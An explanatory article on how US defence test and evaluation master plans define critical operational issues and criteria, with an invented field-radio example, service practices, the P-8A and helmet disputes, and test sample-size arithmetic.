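# Critical operational issues and criteria in test and evaluation master plans

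## What a test and evaluation master plan does and where critical operational issues fit

A test and evaluation master plan (TEMP) sets out what testers will examine on a US military system before the services field it, why, when, and with what people and money. The program manager, who runs the system's development and purchase, signs it together with the test organisations and the officials who will decide whether the program may continue. A critical operational issue (COI) is a question about the system's use in the field that testers must answer before anyone can say whether the system is effective and suitable. For example, a COI for a radio might be "Can a platoon with this radio pass the orders it needs to carry out its mission?" Someone must also check whether the transmitter puts out five watts, but that question is not a COI.

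A test program can produce thousands of measurements, most of which have little bearing on whether to buy the system. A short list of issues lets planners work backwards from the purchase decision to the evidence that could change it. The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, sets the rules for this process.

### Why the United States tests twice

Developmental testing checks a system against its technical requirements while engineers are still building it. According to the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation* (Instruction 5000.89, 2020), program managers use it to reduce risk, verify that the product complies with the contract, and prepare for operational testing. Operational testing comes later and checks whether typical users can do their job with the system under realistic conditions.

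Developmental and operational tests differ in who runs them as well as in what they measure. A program manager wants the program to move forward, and a contractor may earn incentive payments on developmental test results, so neither is well placed to report that soldiers cannot use the product. In 1970 the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, a commission that reviewed the Pentagon's management for the Nixon administration, found that operational testing was too rare and too poorly designed to inform purchases. Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard then told the services to put operational testing under organisations separate from the developers. The Army set up an operational test agency in 1972, the Air Force in 1974 and the Marine Corps in 1978. The Navy had had a test force since 1945. The Pentagon issued a department-wide test directive in 1973, and by the end of the decade it required a TEMP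 for major programs.

Congress added a layer of oversight above the services in 1983 by creating the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director and the director's office, both called DOT&E, oversee the operational testing of listed programs. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes cuts that left DOT&E with fewer resources for this work.

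Federal law (section 139 of Title 10) defines operational test and evaluation as the field test, under realistic combat conditions, of weapons, equipment or munitions to determine whether they are effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users, together with the evaluation of the results. A simulation alone therefore doesn't qualify, nor does a trial in which the manufacturer's engineers take the place of military users. Before a program overseen by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) can go beyond low-rate production, the small first run that supplies test articles and starts up the factory, DOT&E must report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon uses critical operational issues to break this overall judgment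 into questions it can answer through testing.

The law also allows contractor employees to take part in operational testing of a system under oversight only in the roles they would have in combat, such as depot repair. A contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for data collection, performance assessment or evaluation in the operational test. A vendor can therefore propose how to score its own product during development, but the government must decide how to score it in the operational test.

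If developmental and operational testing are strictly separated, soldiers may not use a system until the end of development, when redesign is most expensive. The Department of Defense therefore encourages integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers plan events together and share the data but evaluate them independently. For programs heading to full-rate production, integrated testing does not replace the initial operational test. According to the same instruction, conducting tests during training exercises is efficient but raises the chance that a significant problem will go unnoticed.

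### Effectiveness, suitability and survivability

The current definitions come from Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). *Operational effectiveness* is the degree to which the unit equipped with the system can execute and support its missions in contested, congested and constrained environments. An enemy interferes in a contested environment, other military and civilian systems crowd the same space (such as radio frequencies) in a congested one, and regulations limit what forces may use in a constrained one. Because the definition concerns the unit, an excellent radio does little for effectiveness if a platoon cannot work it under fire.

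*Operational suitability* is the degree to which forces can put a system into field use and keep it there. The official considerations include reliability, maintainability, safety, transport, compatibility with other equipment, manpower, documentation, training and the interface between the system and its users.

*Survivability* is the degree to which a system and its users can survive an attack and resume the mission. The attack may be physical or "non-kinetic", which includes cyberattack, electromagnetic weapons and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. Testers evaluate survivability on its own and assess how it affects operational effectiveness and suitability. For weapons, they also evaluate lethality.

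The line between effectiveness and suitability is not sharp. A confusing menu is first a suitability problem because it concerns the human interface, but it becomes an effectiveness problem if it delays enough orders that the platoon fails its mission. Whoever drafts an issue must decide which category it belongs to. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), or Manual 5000.100, requires suitability measures to cover matters including user workload, situational awareness, "capacity for responsible use" and user trust. That is about as close as the list comes to addressing whether operators can rely on what a system reports about itself.

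### A field radio, from requirement to production

Suppose the Army wants a new hand-held radio for its rifle platoons. User representatives write down what the platoons need, engineers design a radio to meet those needs, and testers plan how to find out whether it works. This example and all its numbers are invented.

| Step | In the radio program |
|---|---|
| Stated requirement | Squads can exchange voice orders and short reports in woods and towns while an enemy jams them |
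| Key performance parameter | Intelligible voice at 5 km (the minimum); 8 km (the goal) |
| Critical technical parameter | The transmitter delivers at least 5 watts to the antenna after four hours of use |
| Critical operational issue | Can a platoon equipped with the radio pass the orders and reports it needs to carry out its mission? |
| Measure of effectiveness | Share of messages that the intended listener repeats back correctly within 60 seconds |
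| Criterion | At least 90% |
| Test event | Ten-day field exercise: two platoons with standard training, radios built as the factory will build them, an opposing force with jammers |
| Decision | Whether to begin full-rate production |

The radio would also need a suitability issue, perhaps "Can a platoon keep its radios working through a 72-hour mission?" The measure of suitability could be the share of radios that last the 72 hours without a failure that stops communication.

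Three of the rows are easy to confuse. A *key performance parameter* is a capability so important that the users' representatives fix a required value for it in the requirements document. A *critical technical parameter* is an engineering quantity that shows whether the design is on course to deliver such capabilities. The chief developmental tester draws these up with the chief engineer, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guidance page *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*. Both kinds of parameter describe the radio, whereas the critical operational issue is about the platoon. Under Instruction 5000.89, critical operational issues should not evaluate technical specifications, but should be "unit focused and tied to unit mission accomplishment".

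Suppose the radio delivers 5.4 watts on the bench and carries clear speech for 6 km on a test range, meeting both parameters. In the field exercise, only 234 of the two platoons' 300 messages (78%) get through correctly and in time. The data collectors trace the failures to the encryption key, which a soldier has to re-enter after every battery change. This takes four minutes at night in gloves. No parameter covered that step, because nobody had thought of it as a property of the radio. On this evidence the answer to the issue is no, at least until somebody changes the procedure or the design.

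A system can also miss a requirement and still support its mission. Suppose a radio reaches only 4.6 km, short of the 5 km set as its key performance parameter. If the squads never work more than 3 km apart, and 94% of their messages get through, the platoon can still do its job. The program still has to explain the failed requirement, and the people who wrote it have to say whether they had another mission in mind or set the range too high.

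The parameters are still needed. A laboratory can check transmitter power years before a platoon is available, and a contract can require the manufacturer to deliver a five-watt transmitter. It would be much harder to require a successful platoon by contract, because the platoon's success depends on training, terrain and the enemy. Parameters also give early warning. Under Instruction 5000.89, operational testers use relevant developmental data to judge progress towards a favourable answer on each issue, so if the transmitter drops to two watts when hot, they can expect trouble in the field.

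After the exercise, the operational test agency resolves the issue, meaning that it uses the evidence to reach an answer and reports it. Each service has its own agency, an independent body that plans, runs and reports operational tests. If the radio is on the oversight list, DOT&E analyses the data separately. A radio might be listed because of its cost, particular interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or because it provides a critical warfighting capability.

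### The current plan format

Manual 5000.100 took effect on 9 December 2024 and replaced the guidebook that programs had followed since 2017. The new outline has three parts, while the older one, which DAU reproduces, had four: introduction, management and schedule, test strategy, and resources.

The first part describes the mission, the system, the threats it will face, the requirements, and the arrangements for managing the tests and their data. For the radio, this would include how far apart squads operate and what jammers the enemy has. The second part describes the test program, including the schedule, each event with its sample size and conditions, the people who approve each test plan, and the known risks and limitations. If the Army could obtain only one type of jammer, this part would have to state that limitation and propose a remedy. The third part lists the radios, ranges, platoons,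 and opposing forces needed, and gives a budget by fiscal year. An issue that needs two platoons for ten days cannot be tested if the budget does not cover them.

The program manager writes the plan with a working group that includes users, developmental testers and the operational test agency. It is submitted for approval at least 30 days before the decision it supports, unless the parties agree on another timetable. DOT&E approves it for programs on the oversight list, and the official responsible for the production decision approves it for the rest. Operational testing may not start until the plan is approved. A large program updates its plan for each major decision.

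The second part opens with the integrated decision support key (IDSK), a table that links each program decision to the measures, criteria and test events that inform it. Under Instruction 5000.89, the program manager builds the key by working out what people already know about the capability, what they still need to know, and by when. Part of the radio's key might look like this.

| Program decision | Measures and criteria | Source of the data |
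|---|---|---|
| Begin low-rate production | At least 5 watts at the antenna; early estimate of messages received | Bench tests; trial by one squad with pre-production radios |
| Begin full-rate production | At least 90% of messages received; at least 95% of radios last 72 hours | Initial operational test with two platoons |
| Field a major software update | Still at least 90% of messages received | Follow-on operational test |

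The table helps planners avoid two common failures, running a test whose results arrive after the decision and running one whose results nobody needs. But it has no column for the critical operational issue, so a reader can see that 90% of messages must get through, but not which question about the platoon makes that requirement matter.

### What the rules now say about critical operational issues

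That missing column reflects the current rules. Manual 5000.100 uses the phrase only once, in a table that says testing for urgent programs must be "rigorous enough to rapidly evaluate critical operational issues". Urgent programs are those that answer a pressing need and can reach the field in less than two years. For all other programs, the Department of Defense requires "measures, metrics, and evaluation criteria" for effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality. The manual's glossary does not define critical operational issues, and Instruction 5000.98 does not use the term.

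Instruction 5000.89 still mentions critical operational issues in two places: the rule that issues should be about the unit, and the passage on using developmental data to judge progress. Instruction 5000.98 superseded the older document's content on operational testing. The passage on developmental data remains in force because it is in the chapter on developmental testing. The rule about the unit is in a general chapter on planning, so its standing is less clear.

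This seems more likely to be a change of vocabulary than a decision to drop the concept. The department still wants effectiveness and suitability determined in terms of missions, and it used the old phrase for urgent programs without explaining it, as if readers would know it. But someone who proposes a new critical operational issue can no longer point to a general department-wide instruction to write one, and has to show which measures and criteria the issue would add to the IDSK. Programs can still add the issues, since the manual sets out only what a plan must include.

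The services have their own rules, which differ on who writes the issues. The Army approves each issue together with its criteria, as critical operational issues and criteria (COIC). The U.S. Air Force's *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2021) reprints Instruction 5000.89 word for word with Air Force additions, so it includes both passages on critical operational issues. The old text remains in the document, although a February 2025 notice at the front states that Instruction 5000.98 has replaced all department policy on operational testing.

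DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry is from April, lists no 2026 revision of either instruction. Instruction 5000.89 was still in use in February, when the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) cited it as an authority. The log does not track Manual 5000.100, so a drafter should check for changes to it in the official list of manuals, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*.

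On 15 January 2026, the Joint Chiefs of Staff replaced the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) with the Joint Force Requirements Process. JCIDS had produced the requirements documents for large programs, including their key performance parameters. The new process gives more weight to problems the services share, according to AFACPO, an acquisition reference site. The December 2024 text of Manual 5000.100 directs large programs to include their "JCIDS requirements", so a test plan written now may have to cite a requirement from a process that the manual does not mention.

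More revision may follow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations for changing the Pentagon's test policies, including that testers should help shape acquisition strategies and that users should give feedback throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO stands by all 13.

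## Choosing the questions and wording them

Anyone drafting a critical operational issue has to begin with the mission of the unit that will use the system. The drafter lists questions whose answers could decide whether the mission succeeds and keeps those where a bad answer would put the mission at serious risk. The drafter then words each one as a question about the system in use, without a threshold (required value), and checks that a test could answer it.

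Much of this method appears in the *Operational Test Director's Guide* (1995), which the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) wrote for the officers who run its tests and amended until 2004. Under OPTEVFOR's *Operational Test Planning Handbook* (2024), planners still work from the mission, taking their scenarios from a mission-based test design, and they organise the data analysis by issue.

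### From the mission to a short list

In the earlier example of the invented field radio, a rifle platoon moves through woods and towns for three days while an enemy listens for its transmissions and tries to jam them. A drafter who thinks through those three days might list these candidates.

| Candidate question | If the answer is no | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Will the platoon pass the orders and reports it needs? | Squads act on old orders, or on none | Keep |
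| Will the platoon be able to transmit without giving away its position? | The enemy can find the platoon and shell it | Keep |
| Will the platoon keep its radios working for the whole mission? | Squads lose contact partway through | Keep |
| Will the radio work with the older sets at company headquarters? | The platoon cannot call for help | Keep |
| Will soldiers find the carrying case comfortable? | They complain, and the mission goes on | Drop as an issue; ask in a survey |
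| Does the transmitter deliver five watts? | Messages may fail, which the first question would reveal | Leave to developmental testing |

To apply the middle column, the drafter assumes the answer to the question is no and asks whether a commander would still take the system on the mission. If the commander would do so without much hesitation, the question is not critical.

A question dropped from the list of critical issues can still be tested. OPTEVFOR lets planners add test objectives that don't belong to any critical issue, and tells them that these objectives are just as important to the test plan.

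OPTEVFOR says choosing the issues is the hardest part of planning, partly because so many people offer to help. It criticizes developers for thinking technically when the job calls for thinking operationally. It also warns its own test directors, many of whom have technical backgrounds, that they can easily make the same mistake.

### What a system must do and must not do

As a remedy, OPTEVFOR has its test directors ask what any new system must do from an operational viewpoint and what it must not do. The worked example is a buoy that a submarine carries on the outside of its hull. If the submarine goes below its test depth, the greatest depth at which it may normally operate, the buoy releases itself and floats to the surface. There it transmits an emergency message at regular intervals until its battery runs out. The message identifies the submarine and gives its position at the time of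 release.

Two characteristics decide whether the buoy is effective. When the submarine exceeds test depth, the buoy must have a high probability of getting an accurate distress message to the ground station. It must also stay in place at all other times, including during high-speed transits and manoeuvres.

The second characteristic is easy to forget because people who want a distress buoy are thinking about distress. It matters because a buoy that breaks loose during a fast transit could start a rescue for a crew in no danger, and it would broadcast the position of a vessel that depends on hiding. The two characteristics also conflict, since a more sensitive latch makes release more certain but also makes false releases more likely. Testers who looked only at the distress message would therefore rate the most sensitive latch best.

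Other equipment has similar pairs. A ship's sonar must detect, classify, locate and track submarines, but it must not generate false alarms or be easy to defeat with acoustic countermeasures. Breathing apparatus for fighting fires and floods aboard ship must keep the wearer alive without taking too long to put on or hindering useful work. A command and control system must give commanders warnings without delaying urgent information.

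Battery endurance and output power are not on the buoy's list, although both affect the chance that a message gets through. OPTEVFOR classes them as technical characteristics, which developmental testers should already have measured, and does not evaluate them directly in the operational test. Operational testers assume that the equipment meets its individual specifications and ask whether the fleet can use it to do its job.

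As with the radio's power and range, the parameter alone does not answer that question. A buoy could send the wrong position despite a strong battery, or get its message through with a battery that falls short of its specification. Even with this exclusion, if testers know or discover that the battery is inadequate for operational use, they should consider how this affects the buoy's overall effectiveness.

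According to OPTEVFOR, once the team has chosen the right issues, the rest of the job becomes "almost bookkeeping". If it chooses the wrong ones, it may not notice until it writes its report, after planning and testing are finished. The team then has to acknowledge in the report, as a limitation, that the testers did not ask the right questions.

The error can stay hidden so long because planners derive everything else from the issues. They name each effectiveness test after an issue, choose measures for the test, and design data sheets for the measures, so the whole team can work carefully on the wrong question. If the buoy's planners had written only the issue about the distress message, they would have scheduled simulated emergencies and checked what the ground station received, but nobody would have watched the latch during high-speed transits. The gap would have appeared only after the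 submarine had returned to the fleet, when the report's author had to state whether the buoy was effective and found no data on false releases.

### Rules of wording

The table shows five common faults, each with a corrected wording. The reliability pair and the corrected safety question come from OPTEVFOR, and the other wordings are invented examples.

| Fault | Badly worded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
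| Hidden threshold | Is the system's mean time between operational mission failures at least 200 hours? | Will the reliability of the system support completion of its mission? |
| Technical parameter | Will the buoy's battery last 48 hours? | If the submarine exceeds test depth, will the ground station receive an accurate distress message? |
| Specification in place of use | Does the radio comply with the electrical safety standard? | Will the radio be safe to operate and maintain? |
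| Two questions in one | Will the radio be reliable and easy to use? | Two issues: Will the radio's reliability support the platoon's mission? Will soldiers be able to work the radio under mission conditions? |
| No test could answer it | Will the radio defeat any jammer an enemy may build? | Will the platoon pass the orders and reports it needs against the jammers in the current threat assessment? |

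**Thresholds.** The mean time between operational mission failures is the average operating time between failures that stop the system from doing its mission. The Navy puts the required value in a different part of the plan, and the testers report the measured figure against it. OPTEVFOR reserves the right to reach a verdict on reliability that differs from the result of that comparison, provided it explains why in the report.

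If the issue specified an average of 200 hours between failures, that number alone would determine the answer. The answer would be no for a system that averages 190 hours, even if its missions last only ten, and yes for one that averages 210 but fails mostly in heavy seas, when the crew needs it most.

This freedom means a lenient tester could answer yes to almost anything, because "support completion of its mission" is vague. The Navy guards against this with the required values, which any reader of the plan can look up, and the written explanation. The Army does so by approving the number together with the question.

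Wording an issue as a technical parameter or a compliance standard replaces a question about use with one that an engineer can answer with a bench test. To avoid this, the writer can ask why anyone cares about the parameter. People care about a buoy's battery, for example, because somebody ashore has to receive the buoy's message, so the issue should be whether they receive it.

A question that joins two functions has no single answer when one works and the other does not. OPTEVFOR asks for a separate question for each capability, but its sonar example uses one question to cover detecting, classifying and tracking submarines. The planner then has to split that question to design the tests. The guide's model plan, for an imaginary weapon system, avoids this problem by treating detection, classification and localisation as separate issues. After an early phase, the testers can therefore report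 that they have partly answered the first and not answered the third.

A drafter can catch questions that no test could answer by writing down what an evaluator would need to know. For the sonar in natural conditions, OPTEVFOR lists twelve things, including how often the sonar detects the targets it should, at what ranges, and how many of its wrong classifications are critical, such as mistaking a threat for a harmless vessel. These lead to three tests and ten measures, which the testers calculate with and without acoustic countermeasures. The drafter could never finish such a list for "any jammer an enemy may build", and no test range could supply the jammers. The corrected question refers to the threat assessment, the intelligence document that describes what the enemy is expected to have.

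The drafter should also check from the measures back to the issues. OPTEVFOR wants every measure of effectiveness or suitability in the plan to relate to at least one issue. For example, if the Navy has set a required probability of detection but all the issues are about the final attack, the plan is missing an issue about detection.

Navy issues begin with "Will". The verb makes some difference, because a single success on a good day could justify a yes to "Can the platoon pass its orders?", while a "Will" question is about what to expect in ordinary use. The Navy's model issues usually make the system the subject of the sentence, which fits poorly with the rule in Instruction 5000.89 that issues should focus on the unit. "Will a platoon with this radio pass the orders it needs to carry out its mission?" keeps the Navy's verb and focuses on the unit.

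### Standard lists

For suitability, Navy drafters start from a list. OPTEVFOR has ten standard suitability tests, and its model plan has an issue to match each one:

- reliability, or whether the system runs long enough without failing
- maintainability, or whether fleet personnel can repair it
- availability, or whether it is ready when they need it
- logistic supportability, which includes the supply of spare parts
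- compatibility with the operating environment
- interoperability with the systems it must connect to
- training
- human factors
- safety
- documentation

All ten usually apply in the operational evaluation, the Navy's main test before full production. In other phases, planners may omit those that do not fit. They may also treat training and documentation as parts of logistic supportability when neither is critical in its own right. The numbering never changes, so maintainability is test S-2 in every plan. Planners can add tests from S-11 onwards, for example on whether the system can be transported. For 16 months from December 1998, the model issues included one on the Y2K date problem.

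A standard list makes it harder to forget something dull but important, such as the manuals, but it also makes copying easy. The question of whether "the human factors aspects" of a system will support its mission applies equally to a periscope and a payroll program, so it gives the planner no idea what to watch for. None of the ten headings is devoted to the accuracy of what a system reports about itself.

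Effectiveness has no equivalent list because the systems range from hand-held radios to destroyers. Besides the issues specific to the weapon, the model plan includes joint interoperability (working with the forces of other services), tactics, and either survivability or lethality.

The Navy has an unusual provision for joint interoperability. If the issue clearly goes beyond the approved requirements, the testers still try to answer it, but they report the result as an "operational consideration" and leave it out of the verdict on effectiveness, so it carries much less weight.

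### Who writes the issues

In the Navy, the test force, OPTEVFOR, writes the issues. It has sole responsibility for the operational test part of the master plan and forbids its test directors to ask the developer for a rough draft. The issues must link to the requirements document, and for most programs the office of the Chief of Naval Operations must approve the plan that contains them. OPTEVFOR chooses which operational quantities to measure, and the Chief of Naval Operations sets the required values. When testers and developers cannot agree on a plan, the Chief's office may convene a group to settle the dispute.

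This arrangement favours independence because the people who write the questions gain nothing from a sale and can ask about things the requirements writers overlooked. Its weakness is that the question and the threshold come from different offices, so one can exist without the other. OPTEVFOR expects resistance when it proposes new measures after full development has begun. If nobody adds them to the requirements or the master plan, testers can still put them in the detailed test plan, but without an official threshold.

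Under the U.S. Army's *Test and Evaluation Policy* (2006), the combat developer, which represents future users and writes the requirements, also develops the critical operational issues and criteria (COIC). For business systems such as payroll software, a functional proponent, the office in charge of that kind of work, takes the combat developer's place. Army headquarters approves the COIC for some programs, and the combat developer approves the rest.

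Each COIC consists of an issue, its scope, one or more criteria, and the rationale. A COIC for the radio, with invented details, might read as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Issue | Will a rifle platoon with the radio pass the orders and reports it needs to carry out its mission? |
| Scope | Platoons with standard training, on foot, in woods and towns, by day and night, against the jammers in the threat assessment; excludes use in vehicles |
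| Criterion | The intended listener repeats back at least 90% of messages correctly within 60 seconds |
| Rationale | In earlier exercises, platoon leaders could repeat one message in ten without delaying the squads; with more repeats, the squads fell behind the plan |

The scope prevents arguments over whether a failure in a vehicle counts. The rationale lets readers judge whether 90% still makes sense when the mission changes. The question contains no number, so the Army format is consistent with the Navy's wording rule even though the threshold appears two lines below.

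The Army gives these criteria more weight than the Navy gives its thresholds. Failure to meet one is a reason to delay full-rate production unless other evidence shows that the system is acceptably effective and suitable. The criteria are meant to describe a system that is "just good enough", and they must include every key performance parameter. The radio's 5 km range would therefore become a criterion. If the radio reached only 4.6 km, the program would have to show that platoons could manage with it. The Army also wants a few broad issues that cut across categories such as suitability and survivability, so it forbids sorting COIC into those categories, as a Navy-style list of ten would do.

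The Army's arrangement gives priority to the user's authority and to early agreement on what counts as a pass. But the same office writes both the requirements and the operational issues and criteria, so an oversight in one is likely to recur in the other. If the combat developer never thought about re-entering an encryption key at night in gloves, neither document will mention it. A combat developer that badly wants the radio also has a reason to choose a criterion that is easy to meet.

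The Army's independent evaluator can add its own questions, called evaluation focus areas, in an evaluation plan that does not need approval from the program's working group. However, the rule about delaying production covers only the criteria in the COIC.

These details come from the 2006 regulation. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Test and Evaluation Policy* (2018) lists a June 2018 edition as current, so an Army drafter should check the wording against that edition. The procedures are in a companion pamphlet, DA PAM 73-1, and Soldier Systems' *US Army Updates Test & Evaluation Guidance* reports an administrative update to it.

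In articles from 2008 and 2009, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC) described working more collectively. Its staff do not write requirements, but they comment on drafts to make them testable, measurable and relevant to operations. They then design the test with a "core team" that includes users, program offices, developers and DOT&E.

The team plans around the operation that users have in mind, often before anyone has chosen a product. For a new tanker and a new rescue aircraft, AFOTEC completed the initial test design before either program had selected an aircraft. A technical parameter is unlikely to end up in a critical operational issue at that stage, because there is no design for it to describe. Early teamwork should also reduce surprises at the end, but testers who helped refine a requirement may be slower to notice that it was the wrong one.

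**Marine Corps.** Marine aviation is partly tied to Navy practice, since OPTEVFOR counts the test directors of Marine test squadrons among its own. The Marine Corps has a separate test agency for other equipment. When the Navy and the Marines buy a system together, they share one master plan, but each service can put its own criteria for the issues in an appendix, so the two can ask the same question about a radio and require different values.

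## Setting criteria, sizing the test and reaching a verdict

To answer an issue such as "Will a platoon with this radio pass the orders it needs to carry out its mission?", testers have to choose what to measure, find or set a required value, and decide how many trials to run and under what conditions. They then turn the results into an answer and weigh it with the answers to the other issues.

### From an issue to a data sheet

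Navy planners trace each issue to the items a data collector records in the field. OPTEVFOR has them attach four spreadsheets to the test plan. One matches measures to the data they need, one matches test conditions to data, one lists the runs, and one traces everything back to the overall test design. For the invented field radio, one path through those spreadsheets might look like this:

| Level | In the radio test |
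|---|---|
| Issue | Will a platoon with the radio pass the orders and reports it needs to carry out its mission? |
| Measure | Share of messages that the intended listener repeats back correctly within 60 seconds |
| Data | Words sent, words repeated back, time of each |
| Conditions to record | Terrain, light, jamming, distance, time since the last battery change |
| Run | Woods, night, jammer on: 40 messages over four hours |
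| Scoring rule | Correct if the listener repeats the place, the time and the task without error |

Planners need to settle the scoring rule before the test. Suppose a squad leader sends "north bridge at 0600" and the listener repeats "the bridge at six". Without a rule, the scorers will already have seen how the test is going when they decide whether that counts. DOT&E's *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures* tells planners to work through example scenarios to check that they can score every case, and to write out the formula if the requirements document leaves it unclear.

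DOT&E also wants a good score to correspond to the performance users want. The radio score could instead rise when a platoon gives up on the radio and sends runners, because the few messages it still transmits may all get through. The data sheet therefore needs a line for orders that soldiers sent some other way.

A test needs only a few main measures, and planners can add others to explain the result. For a missile, the main measure might be the share of shots that hit, while detection range and time to engage show where the misses began. In the radio test, the time a soldier takes to re-enter the encryption key would help explain the result.

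Some things, such as workload, are hard to observe, so testers ask users about them. DOT&E advises testers to look first for something they can count or time, such as errors or minutes per task. If they do use a survey, they should try it out beforehand and ask the same questions under every test condition. They can then see, for example, whether soldiers who pass fewer messages at night also report a heavier workload then.

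### Where required values come from

Most required values come from the requirements document. In its guidebook, DOT&E (2017) told planners to list the minimum and the goal for each important parameter and to cite the paragraph that set them. Using these values is fair to program managers, who have known them since they signed the contract. But planners who use only the top-ranked requirements may be relying on a poor ranking.

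The Navy's E-2D Advanced Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that warns a fleet of approaching threats, shows how this can happen. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Naval Air Systems Command Needs to Improve Management of Waiver Requests* (2015), the Navy made detecting aircraft without jamming a key requirement. It ranked detecting aircraft through jamming, and detecting ships at all, two levels lower, although its own document called detecting air and sea contacts a core function. A test plan based only on the key requirement would have tested the radar only on its easiest task.

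The system being replaced can also serve as the standard. Testers give both systems to similar units on the same missions and compare the results. This works well when nobody can say what level of performance is enough but everyone agrees that the new system should be better than the old one. But if the old system is very bad, the new one can outperform it and still not be good enough.

The third source is users' judgment, as in the Army's rationale for the radio's 90%. Such a number is only as good as the reason for it. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) describes two radars whose reliability requirements were questioned. The Air Force wanted its new long-range radar to average 720 hours between critical failures, but DOT&E doubted that the figure mattered to operations and that it could be tested. A Navy-commissioned panel found that some of the reliability requirements for the Marine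 Corps' Ground/Air Task Oriented Radar had no connection to its mission, and the program office had to re-examine them.

### When nobody has set a value

Testers sometimes find that the requirements document omits the characteristic that matters most. DOT&E's guidance was to try to get the requirements revised and, if that failed, to define the characteristic in the master plan. A definition there gives the testers a measure that everyone who signs the plan has accepted, though there may still be no agreed value for it.

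A comparison with the old equipment can then replace the value. Suppose a platoon with the old radio gets 105 of 150 messages through (70%) and a platoon with the new one gets 126 of 150 (84%). The difference is 14 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between about 5 and 23 points, so the new radio is better, though perhaps not by much.

If there is no old equipment to compare against, testers can report the measured value, its margin of error and what it meant for the mission. A decision-maker can judge a result such as "The platoon lost one order in five, and the squads reached the objective 40 minutes late." But people may choose the standard after seeing the result. Testers can reduce this risk by writing a provisional standard and the reason for it into the plan before the test, and marking it as their own.

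### The dispute over mission-focused measures

DOT&E's *Reporting of Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Results* (2010), a memorandum to the heads of the test agencies, supports judging systems on more than their written requirements, a practice to which program managers may object. The director, Michael Gilmore, had noticed that the agencies were evaluating systems in different ways. The rules of the time gave operational testing several purposes, including determining effectiveness and suitability and checking whether a system had met its thresholds. Gilmore ruled that determining effectiveness and suitability was the primary purpose, and that it depended on whether troops could use the system to accomplish a combat mission.

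Gilmore called it unacceptable to confuse measures of performance, such as range and power, with measures of effectiveness. As the radio example showed, a compliant system can fail in the field and one that misses a parameter can still help its unit, so an evaluator who looks only at parameters can misjudge both kinds of system. DOT&E's later guidance page, *Mission Focused Evaluation*, says that specifications often help in judging mission success but that evaluators must not rely on them alone.

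The Navy bought the P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft mainly to find, track and destroy submarines. Its key requirements covered such things as range and load. For example, the aircraft had to fly out 1,200 nautical miles with 10,000 pounds of torpedoes and sonobuoys, which are floating devices that listen for submarines. None of the key requirements set a minimum for how well it hunted submarines. In September 2013 DOT&E told the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the P-8A was "fully compliant" with its two top tiers of requirements but had significant shortfalls in mission effectiveness. The director warned that, in an extreme case, a contractor could meet every key requirement with an aircraft that had no mission capability. The vice chairman replied that he shared the concern.

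The P-8A had not met every specification. For instance, it could not detect frigates at 110 nautical miles, one of its critical technical parameters. But that parameter was lower-ranked, and missing it did not count against the aircraft's compliance with its key requirements.

The Navy told the DoD Inspector General that the requirements made sense because it urgently needed a new airframe to replace the ageing P-3C Orion, and because the submarine-hunting equipment used mature technology that had already worked on the older aircraft. This explains why the airframe got so much attention, but an operational test was still needed to show whether the equipment would work in a different aircraft.

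The Navy had a better argument about one shortfall, the search for submarines over wide areas. According to GAO, the Navy put off testing this about a month before the initial operational test because it was waiting for a more capable system and didn't want to pay to install the old one. DOT&E still reported that the aircraft could not carry out the full range of submarine-hunting tasks, and Navy officials resented being held to account for something they had deliberately postponed. DOT&E pointed out that the Navy had not changed its concept of operations, which describes how crews will use the aircraft and still included those tasks. The Navy could have avoided the argument by revising the concept, but it would have had to acknowledge in writing that the first version of the aircraft would do less.

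The Marine Corps had a similar complaint about DOT&E's reporting on its Enhanced Combat Helmet. The helmet met its requirements in a formal acceptance test in late 2011, but a helmet's shell can bulge inwards when a bullet hits it. With advice from the Armed Forces Medical Examiner, DOT&E reported that this deformation created a serious risk of injury or death. The Marine Corps said that the effect on the wearer's health was unknown. Officials from both the helmet and P-8A programs told GAO that DOT&E had obscured that their systems met their requirements. DOT&E answered that it had reported those results clearly and also had a duty to describe a system's limitations.

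Passing the acceptance test could not show whether the helmet was safe enough if nobody knew what the deformation would do to a marine. DOT&E was right to raise the matter, but the strength of its warning is harder to judge. DOT&E and the Marine Corps test agency recommended further tests with medical experts. The Marine Corps preferred the new helmet to its existing one and went ahead with full production.

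Disputes this serious are uncommon, and service officials could name only 42 among the 454 programs that DOT&E oversaw from 2010 to 2014. GAO examined ten of the worst and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all of them. Program managers still have a fair complaint when a new measure is added late, after they have fixed the budget and the contract. Their complaint is a reason to agree on the measures early, but it doesn't make the mission less relevant.

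The Department of Defense manual that has since replaced the 2017 guidebook still requires plans to measure "mission-focused performance".

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the radio is allowed to lose at most 5% of emergency messages, and every message sent in a test gets through. How many messages must testers send before they can rule out a failure rate above 5%?

Let *p* be the true failure rate, and assume that each message succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that *n* messages in a row all get through is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want this chance to be no more than 5% for a radio right at the limit, so that luck becomes a poor explanation for a perfect score. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

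*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the testers need 59 messages without a failure. For 1%, it gives 298.1, so they need 299. For 80% confidence instead of 95%, they replace 0.05 with 0.20.

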